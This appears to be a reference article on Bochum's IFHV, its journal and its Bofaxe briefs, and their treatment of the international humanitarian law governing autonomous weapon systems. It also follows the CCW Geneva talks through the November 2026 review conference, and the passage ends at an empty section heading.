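# Bochum's Institute for International Law of Peace and Armed Conflict (IFHV) and the law of autonomous weapon systems

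## The institute and the legal questions that autonomous weapons raise

The Institute for International Law of Peace and Armed Conflict (IFHV, from the German Institut für Friedenssicherungsrecht und Humanitäres Völkerrecht) is a research institute at Ruhr University Bochum, in western Germany. It works on humanitarian crises and the law of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law (IHL). IHL limits how wars are fought and protects people who take no part in the fighting, or no longer do. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets by themselves once a person has switched them on. They are hard to fit into IHL because its rules assume that a person judges each attack.

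Knut Ipsen, a professor of international law, founded the institute in 1988 while he was rector of the university. He was rector from 1979 to 1989, longer than anyone else according to the IFHV, and later became president of the German Red Cross. Thielbörger (2022) wrote in the obituary *Nachruf Knut Ipsen* that Ipsen wanted interdisciplinary research that practitioners could use. One result was the institute's contribution to a study of customary humanitarian law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that aids victims of war and promotes the law protecting them. Customary rules come from the general practice of states and bind them without a treaty.

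The IFHV still combines several disciplines. Its *Mission Statement* traces the institute's origins to humanitarian and human rights law and lists public law, social science, geosciences and public health as its present fields. The institute also trains aid workers in a two-year master's programme with more than 20 partner universities.

Horst Fischer, once Ipsen's assistant, became academic director in 1993, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's press release *Zusatzstudiengänge "Humanitäre Hilfe"* (1999). Ipsen retired from his chair in 2000. Pierre Thielbörger, who wrote the obituary, has been executive director since October 2014, according to his IFHV profile, *Prof. Dr. Pierre Thielbörger*. The institute's biographies of Ipsen and Thielbörger do not name anyone who held the executive post between them.

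The present structure dates from a strategy workshop in late 2020, when the institute cut its research clusters from five to three. Each cluster has two representatives, a senior researcher and a doctoral student, who alternate each year as spokesperson (IFHV, *Have a look at our research strategy*). The clusters cover human rights and humanitarian protection; violent disruptions and forced migration; and humanitarian governance and management. The first includes the law of armed conflict, alongside business and the environment. The IFHV's *Human Rights and Humanitarian Protection*, which describes that cluster, does not mention weapons, and its *Research Projects* lists disarmament only among past topics. These pages describe no standing programme on autonomous or other weapons.

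Neither the IFHV's mission statement nor its research strategy gives a headcount or a budget. Some of its funding is for specific projects. For example, the German Federal Foreign Office funded work on disability in humanitarian action from 2022 to 2024, according to the IFHV's *Current Research Projects*. The institute also has a support association, the Friends of the IFHV, which it says relies mainly on donations and membership fees.

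### Weapons law before the institute and after

Ipsen and Fischer both worked on the law of weapons before the institute was founded. In 1972 Ipsen completed his habilitation, the second thesis that German universities traditionally require of future professors, on biological and chemical weapons in international law. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature that year, but the Chemical Weapons Convention did not follow until 1993. According to the IFHV's *Knut Ipsen Lecture Series* page, Ipsen also belonged to the German delegation that negotiated the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions. Additional Protocol I contains most of the rules that lawyers now apply to autonomous weapons.

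Fischer earned his doctorate at Ipsen's chair in 1984 with a thesis on the use of nuclear weapons under Article 51 of that protocol. Its subtitle placed international law between humanitarian claims and military-political necessity. Article 51 protects civilians against attack but names no particular weapon, so applying it to nuclear weapons means reasoning from general rules about attacks. The parallel with autonomous weapons is only in this method, which lawyers also have to use for them because, apart from landmines, they have no treaty of their own.

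*From Cold War to Cyber War* (Heintze and Thielbörger, 2016), the institute's volume on 25 years of the law of peace and armed conflict, again covered new weapons. One of its six parts is on new forms of warfare and weaponry. Only one chapter in that part has a particular weapon in its title. In it, Stephan Hobe, an air and space lawyer from Cologne, writes about drones and whether air and space law applies to them.

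### What an autonomous weapon system is

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Many states and the ICRC use a definition of this kind. UN documents often use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a detailed ICRC position paper, sets out the organization's reading of the law. The ICRC issued it in October 2025 and reissued it that December with an executive summary and editorial changes.

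The weapon's sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, movement or sound. The system compares the readings with a target profile, a general description of a kind of target, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. This need not involve artificial intelligence. A landmine counts as a rudimentary autonomous weapon under the definition, and so do some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit. Weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target a person has already chosen do not count. The ICRC also leaves aside software that only helps people decide.

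The legal difficulty is that the user of an autonomous weapon will probably not know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where. Unlike someone who fires a rifle at a particular truck, the user chooses only a description of a target. This has mattered less so far because militaries typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and supervised by an operator who can intervene. But the ICRC sees a trend towards using them against more kinds of targets and in more varied situations.

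### The rules

States affirmed in Geneva in 2019, and again in UN General Assembly resolutions in 2023 and 2024, that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about what it requires. The article numbers below refer to Additional Protocol I. Many of the protocol's rules also bind states outside it as customary law, and for these customary rules the ICRC relies on the study to which the Bochum institute contributed.

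Under the principle of distinction (Article 48), attackers must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time (Article 52(2)). Article 51(4) forbids indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.

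The rule of proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) prohibits an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The comparison is a forecast, so it depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it would break the rules. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military factors.

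When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must conduct a review to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances (Article 36).

The Martens clause is named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899, and its modern form is in Article 1(2). Under the clause, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases that treaties do not cover.

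Under Article 91 of the protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces and must pay compensation, if the case demands it, when it violates the Geneva Conventions or the protocol. This state responsibility is separate from any individual's criminal guilt.

### One example: an hour in the air

Suppose a commander releases a loitering munition over an area where the enemy is moving. For one hour it will circle and attack whatever matches its profile of a vehicle, without the commander choosing the individual targets.

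Lawyers disagree about when the attack takes place. Article 49(1) defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which leaves open whether this one begins at release or only when a vehicle sets off the sensor. If the system can strike more than once, it is also unclear whether the hour contains one attack or several. The ICRC treats each engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins at activation. It reasons that humans must make the legal assessments and can only do so before activation, because the system operates without them afterwards. It also cites in support a treaty on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks already apply when someone lays the mine.

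On this reading, whether the commander began an attack at release depends, oddly, on whether a vehicle later turns up. The alternative seems worse, because if the attack began only when the sensor was triggered, an attacker's duties would arise when there may be nobody able to perform them.

On the ICRC's reading, the commander must judge at launch every strike that could happen anywhere in the area during the hour, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Whether the attack meets the requirement of distinction depends largely on the profile. A tank is a military objective by nature, its status is unlikely to change within the hour, and few civilian vehicles resemble it. A utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over is a military objective only while it serves the enemy, and a munition whose profile fits that model may not be able to tell it from the same model with a fleeing family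 inside. The ICRC considers the release an indiscriminate attack if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger a strike, or does not know what else might trigger one.

The commander therefore needs to know what the profile covers, what else in the area could match it, how the sensors work, and how weather, darkness and enemy decoys can affect their readings. A profile of people would be harder still, because a soldier who is laying down a rifle to surrender may produce much the same readings as one who is about to raise it to fire.

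Proportionality would still be uncertain even if a munition never mistook anything else for a tank. The tank may be in an empty field or beside a block of flats, and the commander does not know which at launch. In the ICRC's view, every possible strike must be proportionate, which seems to mean that a commander cannot justify the launch on the grounds that a strike in the field is more likely than one beside the flats. The military advantage is also uncertain, because a tank that matters at launch may matter much less an hour later.

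This relates to an older dispute over how to assess the advantage of an attack. Germany, France, the United Kingdom and several other states hold that it must be assessed for the attack as a whole, and not only for its parts. If the commander had released ten munitions, counting their combined advantage could make each strike easier to justify. The ICRC accepts this where the targets are linked, as when several munitions search for and attack the radars of one air-defence system. Otherwise, each strike has to be justified by itself.

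The duty to take precautions continues after the munition is released. Suppose a column of refugees enters the area after forty minutes. A commander with a live link to the munition can call it off, and must do so if it becomes apparent that a strike would be unlawful. A commander without a link cannot intervene, but the ICRC says the weapon's design does not excuse the failure to act. If another weapon would have left time for a human to intervene, and using it was feasible, the law may have required the commander to use it. A timer that switches the munition off does not satisfy the duty by itself. How far a commander may rely on such features is unsettled, and whether an alternative was feasible is open to argument if it was slow or dangerous.

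Some of these questions should have come up years earlier, in the weapons review. Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, so their approval of the munition for open desert would do little to establish that a commander could lawfully release it over a suburb. If its software learns and this changes how it selects targets, the state has to review it again. The ICRC concludes that a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful wherever anyone used it, if learning could change its behaviour during an attack in ways the user could not foresee.

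The Martens clause gives the commander little to check at launch. Lawyers dispute whether it can prohibit a weapon on its own or only guides the interpretation of other rules. The ICRC excludes the clause from its analysis, along with ethics and accountability.

Suppose, finally, that the munition destroys a farmer's truck. If the commander released it without knowing what could match the profile, there was a violation and the state is responsible for it. The answer is less clear if the commander made every feasible check and an unforeseeable fault sent the munition astray, because liability under Article 91 presupposes a violation and arguably nobody committed one. Some lawyers see this as a gap in accountability. The ICRC insists that people remain accountable for the attacks they decide on, but this does not fully close the gap, since the decision to launch may have been lawful.

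### The ICRC's policy and the forum in Geneva

The rules described so far are existing law, much of it as the ICRC interprets it. The ICRC also has a non-binding policy. Since 2021 it has called for a new treaty that would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to target people directly. It recommends that all others be used only against objects that are military by nature, only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and only for a limited time, over a limited area and with a limited number of strikes. It also recommends that a human be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off, and that they destroy or neutralise themselves where this is not feasible.

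Under such a treaty, the commander could perhaps still use the munition against tanks in an empty desert, if an hour was within the agreed limit. The treaty would prohibit using it against utility trucks near a village.

The ICRC says that a rigorous weapons review under the existing general rules should already impose many of these limits. It argues that a treaty is still necessary because states read those rules differently, and an agreed text would give developers and soldiers clarity. It adds that existing law does not settle every humanitarian and ethical question. The first reason seems stronger, given how much of the example depended on points that lawyers dispute.

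The main forum for these questions is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with separate protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A new protocol could in principle cover autonomous weapons. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has held formal talks on the subject since 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every state in the convention, and most of those who speak in it are government delegates. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block a result.

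## The journal Humanitäres Völkerrecht on unmanned, autonomous and AI-assisted weapons

The institute's journal, now titled *Journal of International Law of Peace and Armed Conflict / Humanitäres Völkerrecht* (JILPAC / HuV), is as old as the institute. "Humanitäres Völkerrecht" is the German term for IHL. According to the IFHV's *About the JILPAC*, the journal's predecessor dates to 1988, and the journal publishes papers, commentaries, case notes, book reviews and conference reports. The institute also says that the journal has influenced academic and policy debate and that UN and ICRC projects have recognised it, but does not name the projects.

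Earlier volumes were titled *Humanitäres Völkerrecht – Informationsschriften* ("information papers"), and the German Red Cross was involved in them. Singer and Neugebauer (2015), in *Tagungsbericht über die internationale wissenschaftliche Tagung „Dehumanization of Warfare“*, a report on a conference in Frankfurt (Oder), list the Red Cross as editor of a 2011 issue. The publisher, Franz Steiner Verlag, lists only the IFHV on its current page, *Humanitaeres Voelkerrecht*. Neither source gives a date for the change. Volume 24 came out in 2011, which fits a start in 1988, but the 2025 volume is number 8, so the numbering seems to have restarted in 2018.

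Berliner Wissenschafts-Verlag, an imprint of Franz Steiner in Stuttgart, now publishes the journal in two double issues a year, totalling about 240 pages. Authors write in German or English and pay no fees. The editorial office consists of Hans-Joachim Heintze (co-editor of the institute's anniversary volume), Nadine Grünhagen-Rösler and Sissy Katsoni. They work with Thielbörger and Robert Heinsch.

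Members of the editorial and advisory boards review all articles double-blind. The advisory board therefore has some say in what the journal prints, and several of its members have worked on these weapons elsewhere. Robin Geiß wrote a German study of autonomous weapons in 2015 and edited a book on them with Claus Kreß and others in 2016. Thilo Marauhn ran a research project on legal limits for unmanned armed systems from 2010 to 2012. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg organised the Frankfurt (Oder) conference. The publisher's list of eleven members still includes Knut Ipsen, whose obituary appeared in 2022.

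### The 2011 issue on unmanned weapons

The second issue of 2011 had the theme "Nicht-bemannte Waffensysteme und Humanitäres Völkerrecht" ("Unmanned weapon systems and humanitarian law"). The pressing question then was armed drones, which crews on the ground fly by remote control. The United States was using them in Afghanistan and Pakistan, while Germany had only unarmed reconnaissance drones.

Karsten Nowrot, a lawyer at the universities of Halle and Hamburg, reports several of the arguments in *Kampfdrohnen für die Bundeswehr!?* ("Combat drones for the German armed forces!?") (2013), a booklet he wrote while the German defence ministry was considering whether to buy armed drones. He cites six articles between pages 60 and 119 of the 2011 volume that seem to belong to the themed issue, judging by their subjects and position. Robert Frau wrote on drones in wars between states, Philipp Stroh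 on drones in conflicts that involve armed groups, and Felix Boor on the drone war in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The other three articles came from outside the institute: Dieter Fleck, a former German defence ministry official; William Boothby, a Royal Air Force lawyer; and Jürgen Altmann, a physicist who works on arms control.

Nowrot goes through the objections to armed drones, and the journal's authors support him on most of them. No treaty prohibits the aircraft. The rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering (Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I) limits what a drone may carry, as it does for a manned bomber, and Frau agrees that it does not prohibit the drone itself.

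The principle of distinction is more difficult, because drone strikes have killed many civilians, though there is no agreement on how many. One American survey that Nowrot quotes found claims ranging from fifty to almost 2,000 for attacks by the US Air Force and the CIA. He accepts that some of these attacks may have been unlawful. But a weapon is unlawful in itself only if its design and use leave an attacker unable to tell military from civilian targets. Drone operators can study the scene through cameras and sensors before they fire, as Frau and Fleck had both noted in the journal. Stroh went further and argued that drones could help attackers plan more carefully and spare more civilians.

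This test shows only that a state can use a drone lawfully, not how often states do. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, was much more sceptical than Stroh that drones lead to greater care. Nowrot replies that many critics blame the drone when their objection is to the targeted killing of suspected terrorists, which states also carry out with snipers, bombs and helicopters.

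Another objection concerned perfidy, which means killing an enemy after deceiving him into believing that the law protects him. People attacked by a drone often do not notice it until it strikes. Frau placed such attacks near the line between permitted ruses and perfidy, but he and Fleck both concluded that they were lawful. Nowrot explains that an attack is perfidious under Article 37 only if the attacker wins the victim's trust by some act and then betrays it, and an attack with an unseen drone involves no such act.

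Soldiers have apparently surrendered to a drone at least once, when Iraqi troops waved bed sheets and undershirts at an American reconnaissance drone. Frau held that a drone's crew must break off an attack at once if the target surrenders or is too badly wounded to resist, even if no one can take him prisoner or treat him. Nowrot adds that Article 41(3) already requires captors who cannot evacuate their prisoners to release them and take feasible precautions for their safety.

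Frau and Boor concluded that humanitarian law permits armed drones. Frau also doubted that states would soon agree on special rules for them.

### What follows if there is no operator

Most of these answers depend on a crew member who looks at the screen, recognises the bed sheet and decides whether to fire. The case for the drone is therefore a poor precedent for an autonomous weapon, which removes that person from the decision.

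Nowrot turns to this problem in the last part of his booklet. Citing Boor among others, he expected that drones able to operate largely or entirely by themselves would become technically possible in two to three decades. By the definition most states now use, that estimate was too late. Rauch (2020), in *Autonome Waffensysteme und Völkerrecht*, a survey of the scholarship published in Halle, describes the Israeli drone Harpy, which searches an area for enemy radar and can attack it without a further command if the crew has enabled this mode before take-off. Nowrot evidently meant a more capable machine that could replace a crew in any situation.

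Nowrot's legal argument is that distinction, proportionality and the protection of soldiers who surrender all require someone to make complex value judgements before an attack. He thought it very doubtful that anyone could program a machine to make them correctly in the foreseeable future, and he cited the articles by Boothby and Altmann in support. Boothby had made the point most clearly in a 2009 book, writing that no known technology could weigh qualitative factors such as the risk to civilians, and that in practice only a person could make the evaluations that Article 57 requires. Nowrot concluded that a human operator has to stay in control until someone can guarantee that a machine will judge properly. He allowed that technical progress alone might remove this obstacle.

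An argument of this kind can become outdated, because it depends on what machines can do at the time. Boothby has since returned to the subject in *AI Warfare and the Law*, which fills a 540-page volume of the American journal *International Law Studies*, according to the ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a bibliography of new acquisitions in its library. He asks what AI would have to be able to do to satisfy the law, and what duties fall on the people who design such weapons, bring them into service and use them.

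Michael Bothe, a professor of international law in Frankfurt, also wrote for the 2011 volume. His three-page article, "Setting the Scene: New Technologies – New Challenges for IHL?", starts at page 219, so it probably belongs to a later issue than the one on unmanned weapons. Nowrot cites it for the general observation that new weapons and new forms of conflict repeatedly put humanitarian law under strain. Its title and length suggest that it introduces a wider discussion, and it would be a mistake to read a position on autonomous weapons into it.

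In 2012 the journal printed a second article by Frau, in English, on unmanned naval systems. Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and crew. Singer and Neugebauer, citing Frau, report great difficulty in fitting unmanned vessels into this definition. Speakers at the Frankfurt (Oder) conference, however, saw few practical problems with distinction at sea, since military targets there tend to be far from anything civilian.

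### Frau on drones and human rights

Frau asks in the title of a third article, from 2013, whether existing international law suffices for drone operations. Rauch draws on this article in asking whether the target of a drone can also invoke human rights, a question that humanitarian law does not settle.

The European Convention on Human Rights protects people within a state's jurisdiction. When a state acts abroad, courts have often taken jurisdiction to require effective control. In the *Banković* decision of 2001, the European Court of Human Rights found no such control where NATO states had bombed from the air without troops on the ground. On that view, a state could kill someone abroad with a drone without the Convention applying.

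Frau argued that a drone, unlike a passing bomber, can stay in the air for a long time and follow one person, who may come to fear for his life. In Frau's view, this fear, or the killing that may follow, is the ultimate form of public power, so the person falls within the state's jurisdiction.

Tassilo Singer, who co-wrote the conference report, disagreed in a 2019 book. He warned against stretching human rights treaties and thought it irrelevant how long a drone stays overhead. His test was whether the machine does something comparable to what a person with state authority would do. An autonomous aircraft would rarely meet this standard because it usually keeps its distance, but a humanoid robot that confronts people face to face might.

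Singer has found a weak point, because if the waiting matters, a state would have to answer for a slow killing but could escape responsibility for a quick one. Frau can avoid this by relying on the killing alone, but then a state would exercise jurisdiction over everyone its bombers hit, and the contrast with *Banković* would disappear. Rauch nevertheless finds the fear of death a persuasive criterion and worries that Singer's approach would exclude human rights too quickly. She concludes that the answer depends on the circumstances of each operation.

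The journal returned to the matter in 2025 with an article by Gaiane Nuridzhanian on the war in Ukraine. According to the abstract, the court had denied in *Georgia v. Russia (II)* that states exercise jurisdiction during the active phase of hostilities. In a 2022 decision on a case that Ukraine and the Netherlands had brought against Russia, it took the more nuanced view that fighting does not automatically exclude jurisdiction and that some military operations can amount to an exercise of it. Nuridzhanian calls for a consistent and principled position. The abstract does not mention drones, but Frau's argument could now have a better chance in cases where a single person is pursued from the air.

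### Autonomous weapons and AI since 2025

Rauch's 2020 bibliography lists only one article from the journal, Frau's on drones. The bibliography is one author's selection rather than an index of the journal, but it suggests that the German debate on autonomy had largely moved elsewhere. Frau and Stroh were part of that move. In 2014 Frau edited a book on drones and the law, which included his own chapter on criminal responsibility for automated and autonomous warfare and Stroh's on the right to life in an increasingly "dehumanised" conflict.

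The journal's clearest example of an article on autonomous weapons is "Autonomous weapons systems: a reflection on state crimes", a fifteen-page article by Lutiana Valadares Fernandes Barbosa and Diego de Oliveira Silva in the first double issue of 2025. Barbosa also published a book that year on autonomous weapons and the responsibility of states.

The term "state crimes" recalls an old dispute over whether a state itself, and not only the individuals who act for it, can commit a crime. The UN's International Law Commission worked with the idea for decades but dropped it in 2001, when it completed its articles on state responsibility. The articles refer instead to serious breaches of peremptory norms, the rules from which no state may depart. The idea might appeal to someone writing about autonomous weapons because, if a machine kills unlawfully and no individual had a guilty mind, the state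 may be the only party left to condemn. Ordinary state responsibility leads to compensation, without the stigma of a crime. The title alone does not show whether Barbosa and Silva want to revive the concept. Anyone who does faces the obvious objections that no court can try a state for a crime and that a penalty would fall on a whole population.

One article is a small share of the writing on autonomous weapons. The ICRC's bibliography, which covers about four months of acquisitions, also lists four articles on the subject from a single issue of the *Case Western Reserve Journal of International Law*. Three of their titles are questions about new treaty law, an update of humanitarian law or the need for regulation.

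The Bochum editors tried to attract more work of this kind. In JILPAC's *The (Mis-)Use of Technology in Armed Conflicts*, the call for papers for the second issue of 2025, they suggested five topics:

- how parties to armed conflicts use new technology
- whether a state is responsible when AI systems play a part in a violation
- what technical progress means for proportionality
- AI and evidence
- social media and misinformation

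The call for papers does not name autonomous weapons, although its second and third topics would cover much of the legal argument about them. Both topics start from existing rules, and none of the five includes the question of a new treaty. The editors said that papers on other subjects were equally welcome. What the issue finally printed is uncertain, because the call shows only what the editors hoped to receive. The journal's 2025 articles in the ICRC's bibliography, including those by Nuridzhanian and by Barbosa and Silva, come from the first double issue.

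In its next call on a digital subject, *Rights, Platforms, and Algorithms*, JILPAC invites papers for the first issue of 2027 on freedom of expression, the regulation of AI from a human rights perspective, disinformation and elections, and business and human rights. Authors have until 15 January 2027 to submit about 6,000 words. Weapons are not among the suggested topics, but here too the editors accept papers on other subjects within the journal's field.

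### Whether existing law suffices

Most of the journal's contributors in 2011 thought existing law was enough for remotely piloted drones. Their position on autonomy is harder to establish. Boothby and Altmann doubted that machines could make the necessary judgements, but this doubt is compatible with thinking either that existing law is enough or that new law is needed. If existing law requires a judgement that no machine can make, it already forbids leaving that judgement to a machine, and a new prohibition would mainly make this explicit.

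Participants in the Frankfurt (Oder) conference similarly agreed that the same rules govern autonomous and conventional weapons, and the first panel concluded that these rules suffice for present systems that are not fully autonomous. One contributor rejected "meaningful human control" as a standard for humanitarian law. This disputed idea requires a human to keep enough understanding of, and influence over, each use of force. Participants were less confident that the rules could deal with unpredictable machines, and some proposed a ban on systems that could learn something unforeseen on their own, or whose lawful behaviour nobody could guarantee. Several doubted that weapons reviews would keep immature technology out of use, since many states had shown that they would ignore inconvenient rules and build whatever was possible.

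Rauch favours new law. She argues that human dignity requires whoever decides to kill a person to perceive that person as a human being. A machine, however precise, treats its target as an object, so only a ban on autonomy in decisions to kill would protect dignity. This argument is stronger than Nowrot's in one respect, because better software could not refute it. But anyone who accepts it must reject an autonomous weapon even if it would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, and must explain why a shell fired at people the gunner never sees respects their dignity any better.

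Accountability is the other main argument for new rules. A paper from GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, points out that humanitarian law places responsibility on the commander who authorises the weapon, while the real responsibility is spread over many people, including manufacturers who may know little about the conditions of use. Speakers at the conference addressed part of this problem by arguing that whoever hands the decision to a machine remains linked to its actions throughout the operation, so there is always a person whose conduct can be examined. They conceded that proving intent would be difficult. If international criminal law requires more than conscious risk-taking, a commander who knows that the weapon may strike civilians and releases it anyway may go free.

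Existing law could therefore be enough to judge an attack unlawful but not to convict anyone for it. Rauch saw the clearest gaps in individual criminal responsibility and thought only new provisions or a very broad reading of existing ones could close them. She did not expect states to adopt the comprehensive ban she wanted, because those most interested in building autonomous weapons opposed one and could block it in Geneva.

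## The Bofaxe briefs and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The journal comes out only twice a year, so for quicker comment the institute produces the Bofaxe (singular Bofax), one-page briefs that explain the international law behind a current event. Ipsen started them in 1988, according to Völkerrechtsblog (2019). Völkerrechtsblog, an online forum for international lawyers, has published them since 2019, beginning with one about tensions between India and Pakistan. Members and associated members of the institute write the briefs, according to the IFHV's *Beyond Headcounts*, an announcement of one Bofax. A Bofax therefore gives its author's view and not an official position of the institute.

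### What the briefs cover

Völkerrechtsblog lists about 100 Bofaxe from July 2022 to November 2026. None has a title or opening lines about autonomous weapons or the Geneva talks, while migration, women's rights and the environment come up far more often. These one-page briefs usually open with the event that prompted them, so one devoted to autonomous weapons would probably be recognisable from the list. Others may mention the subject in passing.

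The Bofaxe briefs do cover weapons when they are in the news. A July 2023 brief discussed the American decision to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. "Testing NATO's Resolve" (25 September 2025) opens with the launch of at least 19 Russian attack drones, along with smaller decoys, on the night of 10 September. In their basic form, attack drones of this type fly to coordinates entered before launch, so they do not select their own targets. The title also suggests that the brief is about the alliance rather than the weapon.

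A less obviously related brief from the same month, by Stanislau Lashkevich, deals with "specially affected states", whose practice may count for more than that of other states when a customary rule forms. If a customary rule on autonomous weapons emerged, much would depend on whether this group included only the states that build them or also those whose people are likely to be attacked with them.

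The list does not cover the series' first 34 years. Web searches turn up no older brief on autonomous weapons, drones or the Geneva talks, but that is weak evidence that none exists among decades of one-page documents. If any exist, they most likely date from the mid-2010s, when Germany was debating armed drones and the talks had just begun.

### Facial recognition and the dead

The Bofax closest to military AI is "Between Accuracy and Dignity" by Jan-Phillip Graf and Jannik Neumann, dated 30 September 2022. News organisations had reported that Ukrainian forces were using Clearview AI, an American facial recognition program, to identify dead Russian soldiers and inform their families.

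The two concerns in the title correspond to existing duties. Under the First Geneva Convention, a party to a conflict must record whatever may help to identify enemy dead in its hands, and must have the bodies examined before burial. Additional Protocol I recognises that families have a right to know what happened to their relatives. These rules give an army a good reason to use software that identifies bodies. But injury and decay can make a face hard to match, and a false match may lead the army to tell a family that a living son is dead.

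Even a correct match raises a separate problem of dignity. The protocol requires respect for the remains of the dead, and the Geneva Conventions provide for official information bureaus to pass on news of a death. A family that receives a photograph of the body directly from the enemy army may see it as a threat or propaganda.

None of this concerns the choice of whom to attack. An autonomous weapon can also find a false match, but with a dead soldier, someone can check the result before calling the family. Graf also wrote a brief with Thielbörger in April 2023 on videos of prisoners of war on Facebook, which again concerns digital technology and people already in enemy hands.

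### From informal meetings to a rolling text

States in the CCW took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The first lasted four days in May 2014, under a French chair, and industry and many civil society groups attended. Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* suggests that states liked the CCW partly because it works by consensus, whereas the UN General Assembly decides by majority. Consensus gave each state a veto, which later held up the talks.

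The formal group (GGE) began work in 2017, but for years it had no draft of an instrument. In 2023 the states asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", wording that left open whether the result would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, combined states' proposals into a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of comments.

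Support for negotiating on the basis of this draft grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered it sufficient, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a page from Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots.

The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" by themselves. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that earlier drafts had dropped "identify" and that some observers objected when in den Bosch put it back. They feared that it would narrow the definition. A weapon that fires at any strong heat source selects a target, but a government could argue that it never identifies one.

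Another paragraph would have let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and work on countermeasures. In den Bosch had taken the idea from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Critics replied that the convention also requires states to report the weapons they keep, which the draft did not. Observers also noted that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training. Several regretted the loss of earlier language on predictability and reliability, and some wanted an explicit ban on weapons that target people.

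### The two sessions of 2026

For the session of 2 to 6 March, in den Bosch planned to skip the usual general statements and go through the text part by part. By the end of the week, the number of states ready to negotiate on the text had risen from over 40 to over 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). A group of African states accounted for part of the increase.

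The last session ran from 31 August to 4 September. The documents page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, includes a revised draft report from 3 September, one day before the group adopted the final version by consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that, before the text was public, campaigners were criticising leading countries for delay.

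In den Bosch presented the result, which he called monumental, to a preparatory meeting the following week. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, records his outline of the report, which characterises these weapons and affirms that humanitarian law applies to them. The report requires human judgement and control where compliance with the law depends on them, and describes how people exercise them. It also contains measures to reduce risk over a weapon's whole life, which presuppose that people can understand its effects. Other measures cover responsibility and accountability.

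Austria was less enthusiastic. Its delegate said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama missed practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, as well as ethical considerations. France, which was pleased with the report overall, listed what experts still had to work out:

- how to review systems after someone modifies them
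- how far a system may change the parameters of its own mission
- what tests and evaluations should involve
- how accountability would work in practice

Several of these omissions concern the points on which a lawyer would most need an answer. A commander who releases a munition to operate for an hour already knows that humanitarian law applies, but he has no rule on how much he must be able to control after launch. Italy's delegate described the report as recognising control that people exercise "directly or indirectly". If indirect control includes setting a target profile and a timer before launch, the requirement for human control may change little.

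### The review conference of November 2026

The group had recommended that the CCW's review conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how to continue. The conference met in Geneva in the third week of November. According to Stanciuc (2026), who draws on reports by Politico and NPR in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and prevented formal negotiations all week. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. The other states continued the talks informally, and negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

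Under the decision, states will "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons under humanitarian law, and a group of government experts will report in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to a Swiss news report quoted by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

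The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Brazil, Austria and other states that wanted firmer rules made concessions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

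The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward, but Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted the outcome.

The new mandate goes further than the 2023 mandate because the experts now have to work on an instrument, not only on elements of one. But an instrument can be a political declaration, and the states that refused the word "binding" in 2026 can refuse it again in 2028.

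### The dispute over a binding treaty

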